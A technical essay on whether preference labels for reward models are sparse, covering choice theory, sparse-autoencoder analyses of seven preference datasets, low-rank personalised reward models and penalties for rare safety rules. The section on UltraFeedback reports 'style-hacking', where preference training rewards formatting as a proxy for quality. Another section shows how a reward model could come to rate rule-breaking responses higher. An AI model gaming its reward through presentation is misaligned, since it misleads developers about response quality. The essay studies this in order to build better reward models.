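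Zero weights also have different causes. The survey used in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* asked respondents why they had ignored an attribute. Some said it didn't affect their utility, which is the kind of zero a sparse model assumes. Others gave different reasons, and their weights might be nonzero in another survey. Hess (2013) advises analysts to include every attribute that may be relevant, unless that makes the survey too burdensome, and let respondents filter out the irrelevant ones.

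A pooled parameter may not be sparse even if most of each annotator's weights are exactly zero. Suppose each of 100 annotators cares about 20 of the 2,048 features, chosen independently at random. Together they care about roughly 1,280 features, so a reward model trained on all their comparisons would need about that many nonzero weights, most of them tiny, even though fewer than 1 per cent of each annotator's own weights are nonzero.

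### Why few cues per choice need not mean few weights

Psychologists have proposed that people use even fewer attributes than these surveys suggest. In Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, published in 1972, a person picks one aspect, such as "costs under 500 euros", with probability proportional to its importance. They discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left. With two options, the first aspect that only one of them has settles the choice. The resulting probability is

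P(A preferred to B) = a/(a + b)

where a is the total importance of the aspects that only A has, and b is the total for those that only B has.

A single aspect decides each choice, but it isn't always the same one. If there are 100 equally important aspects and each phone has a random half of them, about 50 aspects distinguish any two phones, and each of those 50 has a 2 per cent chance of deciding the choice. An analyst who wants to predict choices between new phones has to estimate the importance of all 100 aspects.

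Take-the-best is a decision rule that checks cues from the most to the least reliable and stops at the first one that favours an option. Across 20 datasets, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) found that it used an average of 2.4 of 7.7 available cues and got 71 per cent of new cases right, compared with 68 per cent for multiple regression. These results show that the rule can work well on factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger, but not that people use it to form preferences.

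With yes-or-no cues, take-the-best makes the same choices as a linear model with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, because each weight exceeds the sum of all later ones. The parameter is nearly sparse, although none of these weights is zero. If there are nine cues and each independently distinguishes half of all pairs, the first three decide 87.5 per cent of choices. A model that uses only those three and guesses when they are tied agrees with the full rule about 94 per cent of the time. A short list of features is enough because the cue order is fixed. Under elimination by aspects, the order changes from one choice to the next, so no short list works as well.

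In other models the cues depend on the pair. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suppose that people compare two options only on the features that stand out. In their survey data on the compactness of legislative districts, respondents judged district A more compact than B 100 per cent of the time, B more compact than C 67 per cent of the time, and A more compact than C 70 per cent of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the last two figures would imply that A beats B about 53 per cent of the time. Bower and Balzano's explanation is that A differs conspicuously from B and C in how far its outline bends inwards, so respondents judge those pairs on that one feature, whereas B and C look alike, so respondents consider all the features.

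Their model has one preference vector θ, with a weight for each feature. For each pair, it selects the t features on which the two options differ most and sets the other differences to zero. The choice probability is then F(θ · z_T), where z_T is the resulting vector of differences. If the analyst knows the selection rule, the weights can be fitted by ordinary logistic regression on z_T. Different pairs can use different features, so the choices can be intransitive even though a single complete ranking underlies them.

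Each choice in this model depends on only a few features, but the full weight vector θ is dense, and the model doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed. Bower and Balzano show that θ is identifiable only if the shortened feature differences from all pairs together span all d dimensions. Their bound calls for on the order of d log d comparisons when its constants are moderate, but they may not stay moderate. Suppose each choice depends on one of 2,048 features, all equally often, and the options differ by 1 on that feature. Each weight then affects only one comparison in 2,048. When choices are nearly even, the total parameter error after n comparisons is about 4d²/n, or 2,048 times the 4d/n of a design in which every feature varies in every comparison.

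### What the labels in seven preference datasets reward

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements for language models. It uses a three-step method to discover what annotators reward without listing candidate attributes in advance.

1. Turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model and subtract one response's list from the other's. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 latents of which about four are active for an average pair. A positive value means that the first response has more of some property, and a negative value means that the second does.
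2. Show a language model five pairs on which a latent is strongly active, and ask what distinguishes the responses. Then have a second model apply the description to 300 other pairs, and keep the latent only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
3. Run a logistic regression of the preference label on each remaining feature, controlling for the difference in length.

The first two steps don't use the preference labels. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the responses differ that annotators could therefore express a view on. The third step finds expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response annotators choose.

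Movva and colleagues first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, where correctness may dominate the choice. The table shows how many features have a reliable description, how many of these predict the labels, and the AUC of three predictors. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen win for the first response above a randomly chosen loss, and guessing gives 0.5. The reward model is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B.

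| Dataset | Described features | Predict the label | AUC, 32 latents | AUC, embeddings | AUC, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | – | – | – |
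| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | – | – | – |

Across the five datasets with AUC figures, the latents achieve on average 84 per cent of the embeddings' improvement over guessing and 67 per cent of the reward model's. Their share of the reward model's improvement ranges from 93 per cent on LMArena, a site where the public votes between chatbots, to 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, an early dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm.

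The autoencoder reduces 1,536 numbers to 32 latents, chosen by how well they describe the differences between responses, without using the preference labels. Most of this reduction therefore reflects the limited ways in which the responses differ, and it is not strong evidence for sparse preferences. Predicting the labels afterwards used 98 of the 160 described features, or 61 per cent, so the preferences are not very sparse in these coordinates.

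That share isn't a count of nonzero weights either. Each regression contains only one feature plus length, so a feature can predict the label because it accompanies another feature that matters. In a joint regression of the ten strongest features from each of five datasets, 47 of the 50 remained significant, so redundancy doesn't explain the leading ones. Sample size also affects the count, since small effects reach significance more easily in Community Alignment, the largest dataset.

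Movva and colleagues also varied the number of latents from 16 to 128. The AUC didn't improve beyond 32, although on Community Alignment the number of distinct, describable features rose from 24 to 72. The accuracy test is meant to detect this kind of plateau, but here the AUC levels off below that of the embeddings. If the 32 latents captured everything the labels depend on, the embeddings would have no advantage. The rest of the signal probably comes from many small differences, which an autoencoder with about four active latents per pair discards.

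More of the unexplained signal is not in the embeddings at all. On HH-RLHF, they achieve only half of the reward model's improvement over chance, partly because whether a response is good depends on the prompt, and the embeddings describe only the responses. Adding interactions between prompt and response raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789. The reward model's AUC is not an upper limit on how well preferences can be predicted, although replacing the model with an 8-billion-parameter version generally didn't help.

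Two checks suggest that the features are meaningful. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and a language model judged that 60 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33 per cent for four random inactive ones. Two autoencoders trained on HH-RLHF with different random seeds also gave similar feature descriptions. For this second check, Movva and colleagues give matched examples but no overall rate of agreement, so the evidence is weaker than a count of recurring features would be.

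People in all the datasets tend to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but they share few other preferences. Movva and colleagues compared the datasets by having a language model judge which response showed more of a given property in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, and the users who penalise refusals often choose toxic content instead. On HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers the win rate by 14 points.

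Annotators within a dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, the strongest preference is for lists over paragraphs, but it is also by far the most divisive. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of annotators prefer paragraphs. A sparse fit to the pooled data treats a feature that nobody cares about the same as one that some annotators like and others dislike, if their preferences cancel out, because the average weight is close to zero in both cases.

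### Sparse values and sparse data

These tests can only detect preferences about features that differ between the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ mainly in content, such as whether they mention sustainability or community. Annotators with identical values would therefore appear to care about different things in the two datasets.

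Preferences that are not sparse can look sparse when the compared items differ mainly on a few features. Suppose a phone buyer gives ten uncorrelated features the same weight of 0.3. In the collected pairs, the phones differ by 1 (root mean square) on two features and by 0.1 on the other eight. Each feature contributes its squared weight times its mean squared difference to the variance of the utility gap, so the first two contribute 0.18 and the other eight 0.007. A model with only the first two features therefore accounts for 96 per cent of the variance. It would pass the accuracy test easily, and an l1 fit would probably select the same two features in every half of the data. But for phones that differ equally on all ten features, the same model would account for only 20 per cent of the variance.

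Confidence intervals in the original units show the problem. With 2,000 comparisons and nearly even choices, the standard error is about 0.045 for each of the first two weights and 0.45 for each of the other eight. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.45 is compatible with the true weight of 0.3, and also with a weight of 0.9. The data support a claim of sparse values only if the intervals for the supposedly irrelevant features are narrow and close to zero. Standardising hides this uncertainty because it gives a feature that barely varies the same spread as one that varies a lot. A developer who standardises for the fit should convert the weights back before interpreting them.

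Survey designers face the same difficulty. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2012) warn in *Inferring attribute non-attendance from stated choice data* that the levels and ranges chosen for a survey's attributes can lead respondents to ignore some of them (non-attendance). If every route in a survey has a toll between $2.00 and $2.20, drivers have good reason to ignore the toll, but they might not ignore a toll of $10.

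A feature's weight may also depend on the situations in which the feature varied. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues' examples suggest that annotators disliked the irrelevance of these mentions rather than environmentalism itself. The responses brought up sustainability in answer to questions about formal outfits or building a website. A reward model that learned this weight could wrongly penalise responses that mention sustainability when a user asks about it.

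The best check is to collect new comparisons in which the neglected features vary. If a sparse model fitted to the old pairs predicts choices in the new pairs about as well as a model refitted to the new pairs, the sparsity comes from the annotators' values. Movva and colleagues' first two steps can help in planning the new comparisons, because they show how the responses differ before anyone pays for labels.

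### Labels from AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and a model's judgements may depend on fewer features than a person's. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) addresses this indirectly by examining what a language model learns from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI models.

Ferrao and colleagues froze two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and attached an existing sparse autoencoder to one layer of each. A small trainable adapter reads the activations at that layer and selects which latents to strengthen or weaken, using soft thresholding to leave most of them unchanged. The adapter is trained to give the chosen response a higher probability per token than the rejected one, with an l1 penalty on its interventions. Because all changes go through labelled latents, the researchers can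 see which kinds of feature reduce the training loss.

They used a language model to classify the latents. Style features concern punctuation, lists and other formatting, and alignment features concern concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety. They then disabled the adapter's interventions on each group and measured the loss.

| | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
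| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features disabled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features disabled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both disabled | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Disabling the style features undoes 58 per cent of the improvement in the smaller model and 21 per cent in the larger one. Disabling the alignment features undoes 1 and 6 per cent, respectively. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training uses presentation as a proxy for quality, which they call "style-hacking".

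This isn't a sparse preference. On average the adapter changes 95 latents at a time in the smaller model and 58 in the larger, but the set varies from token to token, and its use of latents has a long tail. The style category alone contains 15,391 latents in the smaller model and 1,889 in the larger. In the larger model, more than half of the improvement survives when both categories are turned off, so that part comes from latents in neither category.

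The style features are also replaceable. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter for the larger model without any style features, its loss was 2.62, which preserves 96 per cent of the original improvement. The smaller model preserved 70 per cent. Disabling features after training measures how much one trained adapter relies on them, while retraining without them measures how much they are needed to fit the labels. Retraining without them had little effect on the larger model, which suggests that other latents carry much of the same information.

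The results may not accurately describe the judge that produced the labels. The adapter learned to separate chosen from rejected responses, but this damaged the model's own writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses, fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76 per cent to zero. A judge that preferred good formatting would probably not favour this output. The features that most easily lower the loss in one layer of Gemma may differ from those the judge used.

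Movva and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between model and human preferences, because the labels in the Tulu 3 mixture come mostly from a language model acting as judge. These labels most strongly favour fluent language (43 points) and answering the prompt (41 points), followed by clear structure such as lists or steps (27 points). Short, minimal responses lose 34 points. Human annotators on LMArena also reward formatting, with headings, lists and bold text adding 19 points after controlling for length. As for sparsity, 15 of 19 features (79 per cent) predict the labels in Tulu 3. The share is lower on LMArena (32 per cent) and higher on Community Alignment (94 per cent), both of which are labelled by people.

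Neither study shows whether human or AI preferences are sparser, because the datasets differ in their prompts, responses and sizes as well as in who labelled them. A fair test would have people and a model judge the same pairs, and would account for differences in noise. Suppose each labels 12,800 pairs, and both have the dense parameter from the second table above, except for a difference in scale that makes the model twice as consistent. The selection rule then keeps 125 features for the people and 543 for the model, so the people's preferences look much sparser even though only the scale differs. To compare them fairly, the developer would need about four human labels for every label from the model.

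## What to do when preferences are not sparse

Preferences can fail to be sparse because every feature matters a little, because people care about different features, or because utility is not a weighted sum of the features. Each problem has a different remedy, and strengthening the l1 penalty rarely helps.

### Many small weights

A parameter with no zeros can still be close to a sparse one. If the sorted weights fall quickly, a few large ones account for most of every utility gap. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, describe the speed of the fall with a condition on the whole vector:

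|θ₁|^q + … + |θ_d|^q ≤ R, for some q between 0 and 1

At q = 0 the sum counts the nonzero weights, so R is the sparsity level k. A larger q allows the weights to fall more slowly. The minimax rate for linear regression is then

R (log d/n)^(1 − q/2)

The noise level is t = √(log d/n). Each weight above t adds at least t^q to the sum, which is at most R, so at most R/t^q weights exceed t. Estimating each of these adds about t² to the squared error, for a total of at most about R·t^(2 − q). Setting all the smaller weights to zero adds the sum of their squares, which is also at most R·t^(2 − q). The best estimator therefore behaves as if the parameter were sparse, with the number of nonzero weights rising as the data improve.

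The analyst doesn't need to know q or R. Negahban and colleagues prove that the lasso achieves this rate in linear regression with a penalty that depends only on the noise, d and n. Similar bounds hold for choices under the curvature condition described earlier.

Suppose the j-th largest weight is proportional to 1/j^a. Then the condition holds with q = 1/a, up to logarithmic factors. The error falls like n^(−3/4) for a = 2 and like n^(−1/2) for a = 1. Dividing the error by ten therefore takes about 22 times as many comparisons when a = 2 and 100 times as many when a = 1, compared with ten times as many for an exactly sparse parameter. At a = 1/2, q would be 2, which is outside the theorem's range.

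The next table applies this to the reward model with d = 2,048 and 12,800 comparisons, in the easy case of standardised, uncorrelated features and nearly even choices. Each θ has length 1. The middle columns show the error of an analyst who knows the order of the weights, keeps the number of them that minimises the error, and sets the rest to zero. Each feature kept adds 4/n to the squared error, and each weight dropped adds its square.

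| Weights | Features kept | Estimation error | Truncation error | Total | l1 error, order unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal, the rest zero | 100 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.13 |
| Proportional to 1/j² | 7 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Proportional to 1/j | 44 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.061 |
| Proportional to 1/√j | 390 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

A ridge penalty gives an error of 0.39 in every row, and no penalty gives 0.64. When the weights are proportional to 1/j, none of the 2,048 weights is zero, yet the l1 error is less than half the l1 error for the exactly sparse parameter. The l1 error depends on how much of θ lies in its largest weights. In this row, keeping only ten features would raise the analyst's error from 0.027 to 0.061, almost all of it from truncation. Keeping 200 would raise it to 0.065, almost all of it from estimation.

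The best number of features also grows with the data, from 11 at n = 800 to 176 at n = 204,800. If the number of selected features rises steadily as data is added, while l1 still clearly beats ridge, the weights are probably of this kind. A developer can still use l1 for prediction in that case, but the selected features will not be a complete list of those that matter.

In the last row, l1 is barely better than ridge. If tests on real data give similar results, a ridge penalty is simpler and does not depend on the choice of axes. The elastic net combines an l1 penalty with a squared penalty. Cross-validation can set the balance between them, but this adds a second number to tune.

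### Different people, different features

When choices are close to even, fitting one model to everyone's comparisons roughly estimates the average of their parameters. If m people each care about k features, this average can have up to mk nonzero weights, which is why the pooled parameter in the earlier example of 100 annotators was not sparse.

Averaging also shrinks the weight of a feature that only one of m people cares about to 1/m of its original size. Finding that feature in the pooled data takes m² times as many comparisons as finding it in that person's data alone. Since the person supplies 1/m of the pool, they would have to answer m times as many questions as if the analyst had studied only them.

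The second problem is that the pooled choices may not follow any Bradley-Terry model, and more comparisons cannot fix this. Suppose half of all buyers give camera quality a weight of 4 and the other half ignore it. Phones A, B and C have cameras rated 2, 1 and 0 and are otherwise identical. In the pooled data, A beats B 74 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two figures predicts that A beats C 89 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 75 per cent, because half of the buyers still choose at random.

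Pooling comparisons can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are perfectly transitive on average. If three equal groups rank the phones A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with a utility gap of 2 between adjacent phones, then in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 59 per cent of the time.

Giving each person their own θ solves both problems, but few people answer enough questions to estimate 2,048 weights, so the analyst has to assume that people have something in common.

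### Shared features

One possibility is that people agree on which features matter and disagree about how much. The group lasso is built on this assumption. It replaces the l1 penalty with

β Σ √(θ_1j² + … + θ_mj²), summed over the features j

where θ_uj is person u's weight on feature j. The square root has a kink only where all m weights are zero, so each feature enters the model for everyone or for nobody. Once it is in, each person can have a different weight, including one of the opposite sign.

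*Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity* (2010) gives a guarantee for numerical ratings with Gaussian noise, and names the analysis of customers' product ratings as one use. If n is the total number of ratings and everyone gives equally many, the average prediction error is of order

(mk + k log d)/n

when the data meet a restricted eigenvalue condition for groups. The first term is the cost of estimating mk weights. The second is the cost of searching for the support, which the group pays only once. For 100 people and 20 features, the numerator is about 2,150. Separate l1 fits pay for the search 100 times, and their numerator, mk log d, is about 15,200.

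An earlier analysis, *Taking Advantage of Sparsity in Multi-Task Learning* (2009), had a search term that shrank only with the square root of the number of people. The paper describes its bound as better than the standard lasso's by at least a factor of m, but compared with the rate for separate l1 fits, the gain is at most log d, which is 7.6 for the reward model.

The group penalty does harm when people care about different features, because it has to keep any feature that matters to a sizeable minority and then estimates a weight on it for everyone. A safer approach is to model each person's parameter as a common θ plus a personal deviation and put an l1 penalty on the deviations.

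With named features, the developer can also choose which ones the model may personalize. Movva and colleagues learned annotator-specific weights on subjective features in Community Alignment from a few examples per annotator, and these weights helped predict new choices. They point out that a developer could let the model adapt to a user's preference for paragraphs over bullet points without letting it adapt to the user's political views.

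### Shared directions

A low-rank model assumes instead that people differ along a few directions in feature space, which the model learns from everyone's comparisons. Each direction is a vector of d weights, and person u's parameter is a weighted sum of K such vectors:

θ_u = w_u1 v_1 + … + w_uK v_K

A table with one row of parameters for each of the m people has rank at most K. One direction might combine brevity, plain formatting and directness, and each person would have a position along it.

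In a low-rank model, rotating the features rotates the directions but leaves K unchanged. Such a model therefore suits the unnamed features of a language model, where sparsity, including group sparsity, depends on axes that nobody chose.

The next table compares the assumptions for 1,000 people and 2,048 features. In the easy case, fitting p weights freely from n comparisons gives an average error of 4p/n, so an error of 0.01 takes 400p comparisons. For the separate sparse fits, I used the l1 error from the earlier table for k = 20.

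| Model | Weights to fit | Total comparisons for an error of 0.01 | Weights for a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same θ for everyone | 2,048 | 0.8 million, if people really agree | 0 |
| Separate dense θ | 2,048,000 | 819 million | 2,048 |
| Separate 20-sparse θ | 20,000 | 49 million | 20, after a search |
| Same 20 features, different weights | 20,000 | 8 million | 20 |
| 10 shared directions | 30,380 | 12 million | 10 |

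The low-rank count is 10 × 2,048 for the directions plus 10 × 1,000 for the people, minus 100 because different sets of directions can span the same space. Even the personalised model that needs the fewest comparisons requires about 8,000 per person for this accuracy. Reaching an error of 0.1 would still take 800 per person, far more than most annotators provide.

### Results for low-rank reward models

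In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models. They freeze an existing reward model, take the 4,096 numbers it computes for each response, and learn a matrix that turns them into a handful of basic rewards. Each user's reward is a weighted average of these, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. They fit the matrix and the users' weights together by maximum likelihood. For a new user, they keep the matrix fixed and fit only the weights, using a few comparisons.

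The constraint on the weights makes them easier to learn from little data, but it rules out negative weights. If some users like lists and others dislike them, the model needs one basic reward that favours lists and another that penalises them.

The table gives accuracy for new users, in per cent. The alternative is one linear Bradley-Terry model on the same 4,096 numbers for everyone.

| Data | Comparisons per new user | One model for everyone | LoRe |
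|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, most uniform users | 9 | 93.1 | 96.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 50 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

The PersonalLLM users are synthetic. Each one scores responses with a weighted average of ten reward models, so the low-rank assumption is true by construction. These results therefore show only that the method works when the assumption holds.

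The other two datasets have real users, but the gains there may not come from personalisation. On the Reddit data, the advantage over a single model falls from 6.2 to 2.4 points when training users provide 150 comparisons instead of 100. Differences between people don't shrink as data accumulate, so part of the larger gain probably arises because the single model does badly with few comparisons.

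The PRISM results are even harder to explain. The 643 training users provide about 2,470 comparisons, fewer than the single model's 4,096 weights. LoRe has 4,096 weights for each basic reward, so having fewer parameters can't explain why it generalises better. Something else in the training must prevent overfitting. Four answers also give at most four bits of information about a new user, which seems too little for a gain of ten points.

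A useful control would give every new user the average weights of the training users. If accuracy stayed near 71 per cent, the improvement would come from better shared rewards. Bose and colleagues find that accuracy for new users rises as those users supply more comparisons, so the personal weights contribute something, but the accuracy table for PRISM doesn't separate their effect from that of the shared rewards.

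*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee for a related model that needs substantially fewer comparisons when the dimension is much larger than the rank. But the guarantee includes a bias term for the part of people's rewards that the shared structure leaves out. This term doesn't shrink as each person answers more questions, and because it is a fourth root, an average leftover of 0.0001 per person contributes 0.1.

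The training users must also differ enough. If they all had the same weights w, their choices would reveal only one direction, w_1 v_1 + … + w_K v_K, however many comparisons they made. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies this condition and requires a population whose weights reveal every direction that matters for individual recommendations. A developer who recruits similar annotators may therefore learn a model that fits them well but fails for people with different preferences.

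Even then, the directions may be hard to interpret. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) starts from LoRe's model and separates the preferences users share from those that differ between them, so a developer can examine each part separately.

### Low rank in a single preference matrix

A model can also have low rank without describing individuals. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for the pooled choices but allows cyclic preferences. If responses A and B have feature vectors x_A and x_B, the probability of preferring A is F(x_Aᵀ M x_B), where M is a d-by-d matrix with Mᵀ = −M. If the features include a constant, an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which M has rank 2.

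For d = 2,048, an unrestricted M has about 2.1 million free entries, while one of rank 2 has 4,093. Ideally, the number of comparisons would fall similarly, but the paper's main results concern regularisation, and only one of its theorems uses the rank. In that theorem, the learner compares exploratory responses, estimates M with a penalty on the sum of its singular values (the matrix counterpart of the l1 penalty), and then commits to a policy derived from the estimate.

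The regret measures how well the best rival policy could do against the learner's. For matrices of rank 2r, ignoring logarithms and several constants, it is at most of order

√(rT)/c²

after T rounds. Here c is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of a response's features with themselves, under the exploration policy. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so the d eigenvalues sum to at most 1 and 1/c is at least d. The bound that Lee and colleagues describe as free of polynomial dependence on d thus still contains a factor of at least d², or 4.2 million for the reward model. They say openly that the dependence on c remains.

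Their bound without the low-rank assumption is of order d²√(T/c). With the best possible features, where c = 1/d, assuming low rank improves the bound by a factor of √(d/r), which is about 45 for d = 2,048 and r = 1. For the same d and r, the low-rank bound is worse if c is more than about 13 times smaller than 1/d. The theorem also requires T to exceed a multiple of dr/c⁴, which means more than 10^16 rounds at this d. It shows that rank can replace some of the dependence on dimension, but not that a developer can learn such a model from a realistic number of comparisons.

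### Interactions and thresholds

Some preferences are not linear in the original features. A detailed answer may be good for a technical question and bad for a casual one, and a phone buyer may care about battery life only if it is less than a day. The remedy is to add features, such as the product of detail and technicality, or a yes-or-no feature for whether the battery lasts less than a day.

The analyst has to compute products of features for each option before subtracting. The product of two feature differences stays the same when the options swap places, so a model that used it could favour whichever option came first.

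Sparsity limits how many more comparisons such additions require. The 2,048 features have about 2.1 million pairwise products. If 100 features and products matter in total, k log(d/k) + k rises from 402 to 1,095, so the sparse model needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons, while a dense model would need about 1,000 times as many. But products are often strongly correlated with the features they combine, and a utility that is sparse in the original features may need many products to describe its curves. It is therefore safer to start with the few interactions there is reason to expect than to add them all.

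### Rare features that decide the choice

Safety rules are particularly awkward because they matter only when a response breaks them. Suppose that exactly one response breaks a rule in 1 per cent of comparisons, that annotators then choose the other response 99 per cent of the time, and that the remaining features are balanced on average. If we code the difference in rule-breaking between the two responses as 1, 0 or −1, its correct weight is −log 99, or about −4.6.

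With 3,200 comparisons, 32 involve the rule. When the weight is zero, the model gives each response an even chance, and the slope for this feature has size

0.01 × (0.99 − 0.50) = 0.0049

Yao and colleagues used an untuned penalty of 0.5/√n for the Llama model, which comes to 0.0088. This exceeds the slope, so the fit drops the feature. Under this rule, the feature enters only above about 10,400 comparisons, and even at 12,800 the model gives the safe response just a 55 per cent chance.

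An ordinary feature with a weight of 0.1 and a mean square of 1 has a slope of about 0.025, so it stays in the model even though it barely affects any single choice. The l1 penalty favours features that are useful in many comparisons over features that are decisive in a few.

| Treatment at n = 3,200 | Weight in original units | Predicted chance of choosing the safe response |
|---|---|---|
| l1 penalty of 0.0088 | 0 | 50% |
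| Same penalty, feature standardised | −2.2 | 90% |
| Same penalty, the 32 comparisons counted ten times | −2.2 | 90% |
| No penalty on this feature | −4.6 | 99% |

Standardising helps because it multiplies a rare feature by a large number, here ten. But with 800 comparisons and a penalty strict enough to exclude every irrelevant feature, the fit would still drop the standardised feature.

Held-out accuracy is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because dropping the feature lowers it by only about half a percentage point, and the standard error with 1,000 held-out comparisons is 1.5 points. The mistake matters when a developer trains a language model on the reward. If rule-breaking responses score 0.5 higher on the other features, perhaps because they answer more directly, the reward model will rate them higher overall, even though annotators would choose them less than 2 per cent of the time.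 The developer should therefore measure accuracy separately on the comparisons that involve the rule.

Leaving the feature unpenalised gives the right weight on average, but the estimate can fail in small samples. There is a 72 per cent chance that all 32 comparisons favour the safe response, in which case no finite estimate exists. Adding a light squared penalty or half an artificial win for each side keeps the estimate finite. When all 32 do favour the safe response, the half-wins would give a weight of −4.2.

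Weighting has a different drawback, which is that counting a comparison ten times also counts its labelling errors ten times and adds no information. If the developer can choose the pairs, it is better to collect more where the rule matters. Raising their share to 10 per cent would provide 320 real comparisons instead of 32, although the model would then be fitted to a different mixture of pairs from the one users see.

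None of this helps if annotators prefer responses that break the rule. On LMArena, where Movva and colleagues found the strong preference against refusals described earlier, the two responses differ on refusal in 16 per cent of pairs. Leaving the refusal feature unpenalised would make the model learn that preference more faithfully. Movva and colleagues instead relabelled the harmful examples, and report a 37 per cent gain in safety on RewardBench 2 with no loss in overall performance. If no amount of helpfulness should compensate for breaking a rule, a finite weight is not enough, and the developer should check the rule separately and reject responses that break it.

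### Choosing a model

The table summarises the choice for a model with about 2,000 features. Its comparison counts come from the easy case, and correlated features will usually require more comparisons. In any of these models, the developer can leave a rare but decisive feature out of the main penalty.

| Model | What is known about the features | What is known about the people | Number of comparisons |
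|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (l1) | They have meaningful axes, and a few weights are probably much larger than the rest | They largely agree, or each answers enough questions for a separate fit | Several thousand or more in total; with 800, ridge may do as well |
| Ridge | They have no names, are strongly correlated, or mostly matter a little | They largely agree | Any number, and the safer choice when n is small |
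| Group-sparse | They have meaningful axes, and a few matter to almost everyone | They share the relevant features but weigh them differently | About 4k/ε per person for an average error of ε |
| Low-rank | They may have any axes, including the hidden features of a language model | They differ along K directions, and the training group varies along all of them | Enough in total to learn the directions, then about 4K/ε for each new person |
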